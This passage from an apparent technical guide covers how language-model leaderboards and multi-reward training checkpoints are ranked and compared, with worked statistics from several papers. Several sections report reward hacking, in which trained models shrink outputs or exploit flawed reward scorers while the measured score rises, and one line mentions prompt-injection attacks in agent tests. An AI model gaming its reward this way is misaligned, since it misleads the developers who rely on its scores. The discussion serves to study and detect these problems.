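More data on each task doesn't necessarily narrow these ranges, because a model may really be better at some tasks than others. Two models can also have the same range for different reasons. On TabArena, RealMLP and CatBoost had identical ranges, but RealMLP's rank was more certain on tasks that predict a number, while CatBoost's was more certain on tasks that sort cases into several classes. Someone with a new task of either kind would learn more from the results for that kind than from the overall range.

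The method needs one score per model and task. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend first combining several metrics into a composite, so the evaluator still has to choose weights. The evaluator could instead treat each component as a task, but that makes sense only when the components are a sample from a larger set.

### A different group of annotators

When people provide the scores, the ranking may depend on who they are. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. In 2,885 comparisons, the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

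Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order, because most of the disagreements cancelled out in the averages and most of the models were far enough apart to keep their places. Switching groups changed a model's win rate with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the gap between two models with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The closest two models were 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of changing places. When Jha resampled the comparisons, switching groups changed the ranking in 28% of the samples.

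A longer leaderboard has smaller gaps between models. Jha calculated that at least one displacement would have an 86% chance of occurring with ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, and would be almost certain with twenty. These figures assume that the shifts are independent and normally distributed, which six models are too few to test properly. They also count any swap, including one between two mid-ranked models that nobody would choose between.

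Part of the 1.9 points may have little to do with expertise. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of the comparisons, so a second group of experts would also have changed the win rates. Either expertise or disagreement between individual raters is a reason to doubt a close ranking, but separating their effects would require comparing two groups of the same kind.

### The best of several hidden variants

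A developer can test many versions of a model privately and submit only the highest scorer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documents that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on an arena before one release. The winning variant's score tends to be too high, for the same reason that a measured minimum tends to be too low. If 27 variants all have a true score of 0.72 and independent errors with a standard error of 0.02, the best of them will score about 0.76 on average. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, which reduces the effect. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the best will score about 0.747 on average.

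Outsiders usually don't know how many variants there were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand. They suppose that all $k$ variants are exactly as good as a rival and calculate the chance that the best one would lead by more than $m$ standard errors of a single score:

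$$\Pr(\text{lead} > m) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_G\big[\Phi(x)^k\big], \qquad x = \frac{m - G}{\sqrt{1-\rho_w}}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution and $\rho_w$ is the correlation between the variants' scores. $G$ is the error that all their leads share, partly because each lead subtracts the same rival's score. For a given $G$, the $k$-th power is the chance that every lead stays below $m$. The lead remains significant as long as $k$, the number of variants, is small enough to keep the result at or below 5%.

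The lead of the model ranked first on version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard would hold up if its developers had tried eight variants whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.56, after allowing for errors in the other inputs. With 27 variants, the correlation would have to be at least 0.849. The fourth-ranked model on version 2 had a larger lead relative to its error, at 3.01 standard errors, and passed every version of the test with 27 variants. Neither result is evidence of how many variants the developers actually tried, which nobody outside knows.

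Most of the leads were too small for hidden selection to matter. Of 394 leads over the next model from another developer on version 1, 391 weren't significant even before correcting for selection. Half of them were smaller than 0.17 standard errors. Small leads are expected when almost 400 models share one table, and the models in 10th and 300th place may still be distinguishable.

Yang and Chen also found that the smallest test can contribute most of the noise in an average. They tested five variants of one model on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a mathematics test with 1,319. With the two tests weighted equally, GSM8K accounted for about 91% of the variance in the average. If an evaluator can run more prompts, the smallest component is therefore often the best place to add them.

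### When more tasks don't help

Agents are models that use tools to complete tasks in several steps. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its outputs into actions. The scaffold is another source of uncertainty when comparing agents, because it may work well with one model but not with another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much this affects rankings on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

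They define the reliability of a ranking as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T n_S}}.$$

$\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models. $\sigma_{MT}^2$ measures how much a model's advantage depends on the task, $\sigma_{MS}^2$ measures how much it depends on the scaffold, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining noise. $n_T$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows, the terms divided by $n_T$ shrink toward zero, but the scaffold term $\sigma_{MS}^2/n_S$ does not shrink.

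On the nine benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited similar tasks would raise it by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing with 300 tasks and two scaffolds, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. With unlimited tasks, the scaffold term would be about five and a half times as large as the variance between models.

The same scores can give a reliable ranking of complete systems. When Hardy and colleagues ranked each combination of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. A company that will deploy one of these combinations can trust such a ranking much more than one that plans to put the model into its own scaffold.

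The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, one measure of whether two scaffolds rank the models alike was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The formula doesn't depend on these estimates, and it also applies outside agent tests. For example, if a single judge model favours one developer's style, adding prompts will measure that preference more precisely but won't remove it.

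Spreading tasks over more benchmarks can make a ranking more reliable. For ranking models across many kinds of agent task, Hardy and colleagues projected a reliability of 0.44 if all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 if the same number of tasks were spread over nine.

### Mean scores and win rates

A ranking also depends on the rule that combines the components. The main alternative to the mean score on public leaderboards is the mean win rate, which HELM Lite uses to avoid averaging different metrics. But this is equivalent to averaging quantiles, so a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the table.

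*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which one model scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tests and a second scores 12, 12 and 8. When only these two are compared, the second has the higher win rate because it wins two of the three tests. When a third model that scores 9 on every test is added, the first model's win rates on the three tests become 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the second's become 1, 1 and 0, so they tie at an average of 0.67. Adding another model with the same scores of 9 puts the first model ahead by 0.78 to 0.67, because each added model loses to the first on all three tests but to the second on only two.

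HELM's Capabilities leaderboard switched from win rates to mean scores in 2025, partly for this reason. But win rates are harder to manipulate, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats each task as a voter and each model as a candidate, so a developer who trains a model on a task's test data is bribing that voter. It then calculates how many voters the developer must bribe for the model to win, assuming that the model gets a perfect score on every task it trained on and that its scores on the others don't change.

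Suppose 22 models take a test with 57 subjects. The leader scores 0.80 on every subject, the last model scores 0.70, and the other 20 are in between. To match the leader's mean, the last model must gain 57 × 0.10 = 5.7 points in total. If training on a subject raises its score there to 1.00, each subject adds 0.30, so it must train on 19 subjects. Under mean win rate, it would need 55 subjects to catch up, because coming first on a subject counts the same whether the score is 0.81 or 1.00.

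| Rule | Tasks needed by the median model, MMLU (57 subjects) | Tasks needed by the median model, BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Gordienko and colleagues reported results for 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Pairwise majority ranks one model above another if the first does at least as well on at least half of the tasks. The order of two models then doesn't depend on any third model, but the results can form a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

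Win rates have a smaller advantage over the mean for models already close to the top, whose developers have more reason to cheat. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of the models could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer under the mean, compared with 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. The assumption that training produces perfect scores also makes the mean look easier to manipulate. If training raised the last model's scores in the example only to 0.90, it would need to train on 29 subjects under the mean and still 55 under mean win rate.

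The mean suits components that share a scale and tables whose models change often, while mean win rate suits components with incompatible scales and a fixed list of models. If the two rules order a pair of models differently, the difference is worth reporting.

### A checklist for one order

The order of two models tells a reader little if any of the following is true:

- It often reverses when the evaluator resamples the prompts, or resamples the components if the ranking is supposed to apply to new ones.
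- It reverses under other weights that the evaluator would have been equally willing to use.
- It reverses under another defensible rule, such as the minimum or mean win rate instead of the mean.
- It reverses when the evaluator drops one component.

The table applies these checks to the five models, with 500 prompts and the same standard deviations as before.

| Order by mean | Reverses in resamples | Reverses under other safety weights | Reverses under the minimum | Reverses if one component is dropped |
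|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 38% | above 0.341 | yes | yes (correctness or instruction-following) |
| B above D | 12% | above 0.373 | no | yes (correctness or instruction-following) |
| D above C | 28% | below 0.313 | yes | yes (safety) |
| B above C | 4% | never | no | no |
| C above E | almost never | never | no | no |

Ranking A above B fails every check, while ranking C above E passes them all. B dominates C, so no weights can reverse their order, but B's leads of 0.01 on two components are within the noise, so 500 prompts are not quite enough to establish that dominance. More prompts would be worth testing for B and C, but not for A and B.

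Dropping a component can change the ranking on large benchmarks too. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) ranked variants of one model design on different subsets of SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and several variants came first, depending on the subset. A missing score has the same effect as a dropped component. In another example from *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models*, a model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 appears to beat one with 0.8 on all three tests if the first model's developer leaves out the 0.

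The checklist can be too strict, because someone with enough freedom to choose weights and rules can reverse the order of any two models unless one dominates the other. The evaluator should therefore list the alternative weights and rules before seeing the scores. A company that knows how much each kind of failure costs can skip the checks on weights and rules, since those costs determine both.

### Publishing groups instead of places

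When neighbouring models fail the checks, the evaluator can publish groups of tied models. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does this for Tau2, a test of customer-service agents. On its airline and retail tasks, five of the seven models share the top group. On its telecom tasks, one model leads alone, though that result depends on how the analysis treats related tasks. On a longer leaderboard in the same paper, the two models tied for 9th and 10th place could each rank anywhere from 5th to 21st, even at 80% confidence.

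Grouping models by rank can hide differences between them when their rank intervals overlap in a chain. Neuhof and Benjamini calculated rank intervals for 45 models from Arena votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place, and the next seven models all had intervals between 2 and 8. Intervals cross every boundary between places except those after 1st, 8th and 40th, so the 32 models in places 9 to 40 form one group. Yet the interval for the top model in that group ends at 11th place, and another model's interval starts at 36th. Publishing each model's interval next to its score avoids treating these two models as tied.

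Wide gaps between models can make a ranking robust to nearly all of these checks. *DashArena* (2026) compares eight models on 120 tasks that involve building interactive data dashboards. Two statistical models of the votes, the average win rate, and equal weighting of tasks all gave the same order. Weighting every topic equally swapped only DeepSeek and Gemini, whose scores were too close to separate. Leaving out any one topic changed the order of at most two of the 28 pairs of models, and no model moved more than two places.

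The top three models were the same in all 300 random samples of 100 tasks. Samples that large contain most of the full set's tasks, so their rankings are bound to be similar. In a harder test with samples of 25 tasks, the average Kendall's tau with the full ranking was 0.81, which means that two or three pairs of models typically changed places. *DashArena* concludes that small studies can't separate the closely spaced models in the middle of the ranking.

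## Choosing a checkpoint from training with several rewards

During training, a model's total reward can rise while the model gets worse at its task. Lu and Jiang trained a small language model to summarise news articles, rewarding it for covering the content of a reference summary, adding nothing the reference lacks, and being brief. By the end, the summaries had shrunk from 44 tokens (words or parts of words) to about four.

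| Component | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.241 | 0.054 |
| Faithfulness | 0.155 | 0.794 |
| Conciseness | 1.000 | 0.944 |
| Mean | 0.465 | 0.597 |

The mean rose because a four-token summary can contain little that is not in the reference. A developer who compared checkpoints by total reward would rank those from the end of this run above those from the start.

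### Accuracy rises, then falls

The main experiments use MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each response can earn three pass-or-fail rewards. Accuracy requires the correct final answer, clarity requires visible steps as well as an answer, and conciseness requires fewer tokens than the average training response so far. Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining these rewards. Five combine the scores, for example by weighting them equally or by giving extra weight to whichever component is furthest from its best value. The other four combine the gradients, which are the separate changes to the model that would raise each reward.

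On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small open model, eight of the nine methods made responses shorter and clearer, but accuracy fell from an early peak. The ninth, PAMA, never learned the task. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model of similar size, seven methods improved all three components. Of the other two, PAMA failed again and equal weighting lost accuracy. When two larger models were trained with the same data and method, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base.

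Lu and Jiang call this pattern cross-objective interference. A component is affected if it falls from its peak by more than both its usual step-to-step noise and 15% of its range while another component improves. They link the difference between models to how easily training can improve each model's combined score. The quantities in that analysis take too much compute to measure in current models, so the explanation remains untested.

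Accuracy might have fallen simply because long training runs are unstable. To check, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone.

| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Mean | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 0.675 | 505 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 0.773 | 113 |

The model trained on all three rewards has the higher mean but solves a third fewer problems. Neither model dominates the other, so someone who needs short answers might still prefer the model trained on all three.

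The conciseness scores are not strictly comparable across runs, because each run's standard depends on the length of its own earlier responses. The standard also tightens within a run as training responses get shorter, so a response that passed at step 50 could fail at step 300. Token count is a better measure for comparing checkpoints.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. Lu and Jiang measured test accuracy every five steps on about 100 problems, and defined the drop as the highest measurement minus the average of the last five. The highest of some 60 noisy measurements is usually above the true accuracy. In the run trained on accuracy alone, average accuracy rose from 0.506 over steps 20 to 40 to 0.535 at the end, yet by their definition it dropped by 0.059. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.465 to 0.359 between the same two periods, a loss of 0.106 instead of the reported 0.141.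 Interference is still clear, but part of the reported drop probably comes from measuring it from the highest value.

### The covariance rule

Training makes responses with a high total reward more likely. A component therefore improves if those responses also tend to score well on it, and gets worse if they tend to score badly.

To derive this, suppose one small training step multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta s}$, where $s$ is its total reward and $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. For small $\eta$, the multiplier is about $1 + \eta(s - \bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average total. The average of component $m$ therefore changes by $\eta$ times the average of $r_m(s - \bar{s})$, which is the covariance of the component with the total:

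$$\text{change in } r_m \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_y(r_m, s)\big].$$

The covariance is across the responses $y$ to one prompt, and the outer average is over prompts $x$.

Suppose a model gives only two responses to a prompt. One is correct but long and unstructured, so it scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for clarity and conciseness. The other is wrong but short and tidy, with the opposite scores. With equal weights, their totals are 1/3 and 2/3. If $p$ is the probability of the wrong response, the covariance of accuracy with the total is

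$$p(1-p)(1-0)\left(\tfrac{1}{3}-\tfrac{2}{3}\right),$$

or −0.083 when the two are equally likely. With $\eta = 0.3$, one step lowers expected accuracy from 0.50 to 0.475. After 30 steps, accuracy is 0.05, while the expected total has risen from 0.50 to 0.65. Accuracy would improve only if its weight were above one half.

The rule doesn't explain every decline. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the "helpfulness" component had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value, as the rule suggests. But on MATH-500, the covariance for accuracy was almost never negative, and test accuracy still fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the rule covering only a single small step. It may also arise because the derivation lets the responses to each prompt change separately, whereas a real update changes parameters that all prompts share.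 Another possible reason is that the covariances come from training prompts, while accuracy is measured on test problems. Low covariance is a warning sign, but a developer still has to measure each component.

### Correcting the weights during training

Lu and Jiang use the rule in a method called COVER. It tracks a covariance for each component and raises that component's weight whenever a moving average falls below a target. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on MATH-500.

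| | Equal weights | COVER, target 0.15 | COVER, target 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.358 | 0.351 | 0.435 |
| Drop from peak accuracy | 0.149 | 0.165 | 0.101 |
| Final conciseness | 0.959 | 0.979 | 0.859 |
| Tokens per response | 116 | 106 | 189 |
| Accuracy's final share of the weight | 33% | 38% | 74% |

COVER raised accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 only at the highest of six targets, 0.40. At the default target of 0.15, it did no better than equal weighting. The gain at 0.40 is about 2.5 standard errors, slightly less than the 2.8 needed for significance at the 5% level with three runs per setting. Conciseness also fell, and Lu and Jiang acknowledge that the result isn't a Pareto improvement.

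Keeping an earlier checkpoint from equal weighting may work as well as using COVER. In the comparison with accuracy-only training, equal weighting averaged 0.465 over steps 20 to 40, above COVER's final 0.435. Those early checkpoints may be worse on clarity or length, so a developer would need their scores on every component to decide. COVER also failed to prevent the four-token summaries, because coverage collapsed before its weight had risen far enough.

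### When different score vectors look the same

Some of the information in the separate rewards disappears before the model is updated. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model gives several responses to each prompt. The algorithm adds up the rewards of each response, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

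Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart the total rewards are. Two responses with totals of 0 and 1 get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Two responses with totals of 0 and 2 get the same advantages, although the better one earns both rewards instead of one.

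Adding the rewards also makes responses with equal totals indistinguishable, even if their individual rewards differ. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRLa* that, for continuous rewards in image captioning, a response's GRPO advantage depends only on its total reward once the competing responses are fixed.

GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A_j = \sum_k \frac{r_{jk} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}.$$

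It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts to keep their size stable. In the two-response example, the pair with totals of 0 and 2 now gets −1.41 and 1.41, twice the advantages of the other pair.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, make a smaller change. The variance of a total is the sum of all the covariances between its components, so a reward with a large numerical range can dominate GRPO's denominator. CorrGRPO replaces those covariances with correlations $\hat\rho_{kl}$ and leaves the numerator alone:

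$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \hat\rho_{kl}}}.$$

The table applies all three formulas to an invented group of four responses, before GDPO's batch rescaling.

| Correct | Short | Total | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 | −0.82 |

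GDPO gives the correct response a higher advantage than the short ones because only one response in four is correct. It uses the same z-score that an evaluator might use to put models' components on one scale. In both uses, a component's effective weight depends on how much the responses or models being compared happen to differ on it. In a group of 16 responses, correctness counts about twice as much when only one is correct, or when all but one are, as when half are correct.

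CorrGRPO gives the first three responses the same advantage because its numerator is still the total. It changes only how strongly each prompt affects the update. In the two-response example, it doesn't distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2 either.

Normalising each reward separately can still give different responses the same advantage. Liu and colleagues expect GDPO to give non-zero advantages to three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. With equal weights, however, the two normalised rewards cancel, so all three advantages are zero.

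### What the new algorithms improved

Liu and colleagues trained three models to solve mathematics problems correctly within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
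| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beats GRPO on both components for all three models. But both algorithms leave accuracy lower than it was before training, and comparing only the two trained models would not show this. Across the five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO has fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 cases. Its accuracy is higher in 10 cases and tied in one.

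The pattern was similar on the other tasks. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 learned to call software tools, its average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of responses correctly, compared with 76.3%. In a coding task with three rewards, GDPO led to fewer bugs and overlong responses than GRPO on all four benchmarks, but the share of tests passed differed by at most 0.7 points.

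The training curves show that the last checkpoint can be a poor choice. On DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both algorithms reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. After about 400 of the 500 steps, correctness under GRPO began to fall and the longest responses grew sharply, although the length reward stayed close to its maximum. When a reward component is near its maximum, a developer needs to look at the underlying quantity, here the number of tokens.

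Changing the weights did little to protect correctness. Halving the weight on length moved the share of overlong AIME responses by less than one point with either algorithm. Giving the length reward only to short responses that were also correct worked better. With this reward, DeepSeek-R1-7B trained with GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, above its starting accuracy, with 12.3% of responses over the limit. The condition works like a floor on each response, since a wrong answer earns no reward for being short.

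CorrGRPO also did better than GRPO on one component and worse on another. On a test of 228 coding problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO solved 24.1%, compared with 16.2% for GDPO and 15.8% for GRPO. But 80.7% of its programs ran without errors, the same as before training and less than GRPO's 85.5%.

Hu and colleagues report that models trained with CorrGRPO make up the entire Pareto front for correctness and speed, but they measure speed only on programs that pass every test. The smallest model is on the front because 67.9% of its passing programs ran faster than the reference solution, even though it solved only nine problems.

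A combined score hides a different loss in their agent tests, where attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. For Qwen2.5-7B, a score that combines usefulness with resistance to attack rose from 84.5% under GRPO to 86.0% under CorrGRPO, but successful attacks also rose, from one to five out of 390.

### Training on the weaker score

MINT, the emotional-support project, uses the minimum of two scores to choose training examples. The model writes eight candidate replies for each turn, and a judge scores each reply for task progress and relationship quality. MINT marks the reply with the highest minimum as preferred and the reply with the lowest as rejected. Direct preference optimization, a standard method, then trains the model to favour the preferred reply over the rejected one.

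MINT can reject a balanced reply, although Tu and colleagues describe the rejected reply as the most lopsided. If the candidates score (0.9, 0.4), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.1), MINT marks the second as preferred and the third as rejected, even though the third's scores are equal, because both are low. Selecting by the sum would also reject the third, but would prefer the first.

On emotional support, task progress rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and relationship quality from 0.47 to 0.71. The average of the weaker score in each turn rose from 0.37 to 0.64, and the average gap between the two scores fell from 0.26 to 0.16. On a second task, price negotiation, the weaker score rose from 0.583 to 0.657.

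These results don't show that the minimum is a better selection rule than the sum. Tu and colleagues describe selection by the sum but report no run that uses it. Both components rose a great deal, so picking the best of eight replies by either rule might have produced much of the gain. They saved every candidate with its scores, so they could make the comparison without running the judge again.

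The same judge model selected the training pairs and graded the results. If it overrates some sympathetic phrases, training will teach the model to use them, and the final evaluation will count that as an improvement. Using the same judge also weakens the claim that MINT's replies are better than those of the human supporters. A different judge, or people comparing replies without knowing their source, would provide better evidence.

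The choice of baseline also matters. The emotional-support figures above compare MINT with a model that had been trained to imitate human supporters. In full conversations with a simulated user, the imitation model averaged 0.147 on the weaker score, and MINT raised this to 0.292. The original model, before either kind of training, averaged 0.315. MINT scored clearly higher than the original model on the first turn, but was no longer ahead by the fifth.

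### When the summary becomes the target

A score that summarises a finished model fairly well can become misleading once developers train on it. Training reinforces responses that score well for any reason, including mistakes in the scoring. This can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises while the quality it is supposed to measure falls.

*Strong Reward Only*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, reports that optimising several rewards "does not inherently prevent reward hacking" in models that generate images. A second reward model may give a low score to a response that the first wrongly scores highly, but this depends on how reliable the reward models are. If two of them share a weakness, the model being trained can exploit both at once, and adding a third unreliable one may create another weakness.

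In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a reward model's reliability by how often it agreed with people about which of two images was better. CLIP, a common measure of how well an image matches its prompt, agreed 60.3% of the time, while HP, a model of human preferences, agreed 88.5% of the time. They then trained an image model on CLIP alone and tracked four scores. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3% and ICT, another measure of the match to the prompt, by 6.2%, but the two human-preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. The four changes still averaged a gain of 1.6%.

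To detect such cases, Ba and colleagues count the share of images that beat the baseline on every reward and the share that lose on every reward. Their training method improved all four scores on 17.1% of images, compared with the 6.25% expected if training had no effect and the scores were independent. Counting this way can show trade-offs that an average hides, but not errors that all the reward models share.

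The finding comes from images and may not fully apply to language models, although Lu and Jiang report similar cases. Their helpfulness reward on IFEval counts words, up to 150. One of the nine methods reached a perfect helpfulness score of 1.000 while satisfying 54% of the instructions.

Training on the weakest component doesn't solve this either. On the same test, the method that gives extra weight to the component furthest from its best value ended up producing one-token responses, which scored 0 for helpfulness and 1 for conciseness. Even when such a method works as intended, it mostly optimizes one component, so flaws in how that component is scored matter more.

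### A procedure for choosing the checkpoint

The developer first scores every saved checkpoint, and the model from before training, on the same validation prompts, which must not be among the training prompts. The earlier model is included because it may still be best on some component. The developer also needs to replace any score whose standard changes during training, such as conciseness relative to earlier responses, with one whose standard is fixed. The table shows an invented run scored on 500 prompts.

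| Step | Correctness | Instruction-following | Safety | Mean | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.617 | none |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.643 | 200, 300 |
| 200 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.720 | none |
| 300 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.750 | none |
| 400 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.760 | none |
| 500 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.753 | 600 |
| 600 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.770 | none |

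The next step is to plot each component separately and mark its peak. Correctness peaks at step 300, safety is highest before training, and instruction-following peaks at step 600. The mean also peaks at step 600, where correctness is 0.07 below its peak and 45 more of the 500 responses are unsafe than before training. When checkpoints are frequent, averaging each score with those of neighbouring checkpoints makes a lucky measurement less likely to look like a peak.

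The developer can then rule out steps 100 and 500, since other checkpoints dominate them. But step 600 beats step 500 by only 0.01 on correctness and safety, which could easily be noise. When margins are this narrow, the developer needs to run a paired test before deleting a checkpoint for good.

Five candidates remain, and choosing among them requires a minimum acceptable score or a set of weights. Suppose the lower bound of the plausible range for the product's safety pass rate must be at least 0.75. Step 600 fails because its measured rate is only 0.74. Step 400 also fails because its measured rate is 0.76 but its lower bound is 0.729. Step 300 passes with a lower bound of 0.771 and has the highest mean of the remaining checkpoints. Its weakest component score is also the highest of all seven checkpoints.

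Finally, the developer checks step 300 on scores that played no part in training or selection. This requires new prompts, because the validation scores of a chosen checkpoint tend to be slightly too high. It also requires a different scoring method, such as a judge from another developer, human raters, or an automatic check that was not among the rewards. The developer should run the same check on steps 0 and 600 to see whether training improved the model and whether stopping early preserved correctness and safety. If step 300 scores well only with the judge used in training, the developer should suspect reward hacking and try another candidate. That candidate needs new prompts too, since the first set has now influenced the choice.

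## Working through a published results table

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) tests seven language models as managers of a simulated online clothing shop. It reports each model's component scores as well as its weighted average, so a reader can check most of the ranking without the raw data.

### The shop and its three scores

The shop opens with 18 months of sales history. A model can set prices, order stock from 40 suppliers, ship orders, refund returns and read sales reports. Each of the 11 tasks lasts 30 to 45 simulated days, and most include a problem such as the failure of the biggest supplier, a defective batch or an unannounced fall in demand. Time advances in half-day windows that each allow 11 to 20 operations, so a model that reads too many reports may have none left for shipping orders.

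Every model attempted each task nine times, three times on each of three random seeds, which makes 99 runs per model. The score for a run is

$$R = 0.7 \times \text{business} + 0.2 \times \text{reliability} + 0.1 \times \text{continuity}.$$

Business measures how much the shop's net assets grew. A score of 0 means they grew no more than they would under a script that attends every window and does nothing, and scores can't go below 0 or above 1. Reliability is the average of the rates for shipping orders on time and for handling returns. Continuity is the share of the task's windows that the model attended.

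| | Business | Reliability | Continuity | Weighted average | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 1.000 | 0.668 | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 1.000 | 0.629 | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 1.000 | 0.587 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 1.000 | 0.552 | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 1.000 | 0.538 | 19% |
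| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 1.000 | 0.387 | 8% |
| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.708 | 39% |

A run passes if its weighted average clears a threshold based on the scores of scripted policies. Because the threshold applies to the average, good business results can make up for poor service. All seven models would fail if the minimum reliability were set at the human level of 0.944.

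Late orders and ignored returns lead to fines, which reduce net assets, so poor reliability also lowers the business score and counts for more than its weight of 0.2. The exact top of the business scale is unclear, but it must be higher than the growth achieved by the best scripted policy, where Raghuvanshi and colleagues place it. With the top there, that policy would score 1 on business and, if it attended every window, at least 0.8 overall, but no scripted policy scores above 0.78 on any task. The business score of 0.614 is therefore a better result than their description suggests.

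### When every model gets full marks

All seven models have a continuity score of 1.000, so the component is saturated. It adds 0.1 to every model's weighted average and leaves the gaps between models unchanged. Of the remaining weight, 78% goes to business and 22% to reliability.

One model strictly dominates another only if it scores higher on every component, so a single tie rules out strict dominance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores higher than Muse Spark 1.2 by 0.388 on business and 0.208 on reliability, but it doesn't strictly dominate Muse because they tie on continuity. All seven models tie on continuity, so the strict Pareto front contains all of them, including Muse, which is last on business and reliability.

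The ordinary front contains only DeepSeek, but this depends on the ties being exact. Missing one window in a 60-window task would lower a model's continuity over 99 runs by about 0.00017, and the score would still round to 1.000 in the table. If DeepSeek had missed one of its 6,390 windows and Muse none, Muse would join the ordinary front. Min-max scaling would then stretch that one missed window to the full range of the component, lowering DeepSeek's weighted average by 0.1.

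The simplest solution is to report continuity but leave it out of the comparison. DeepSeek is then alone on the front under either definition.

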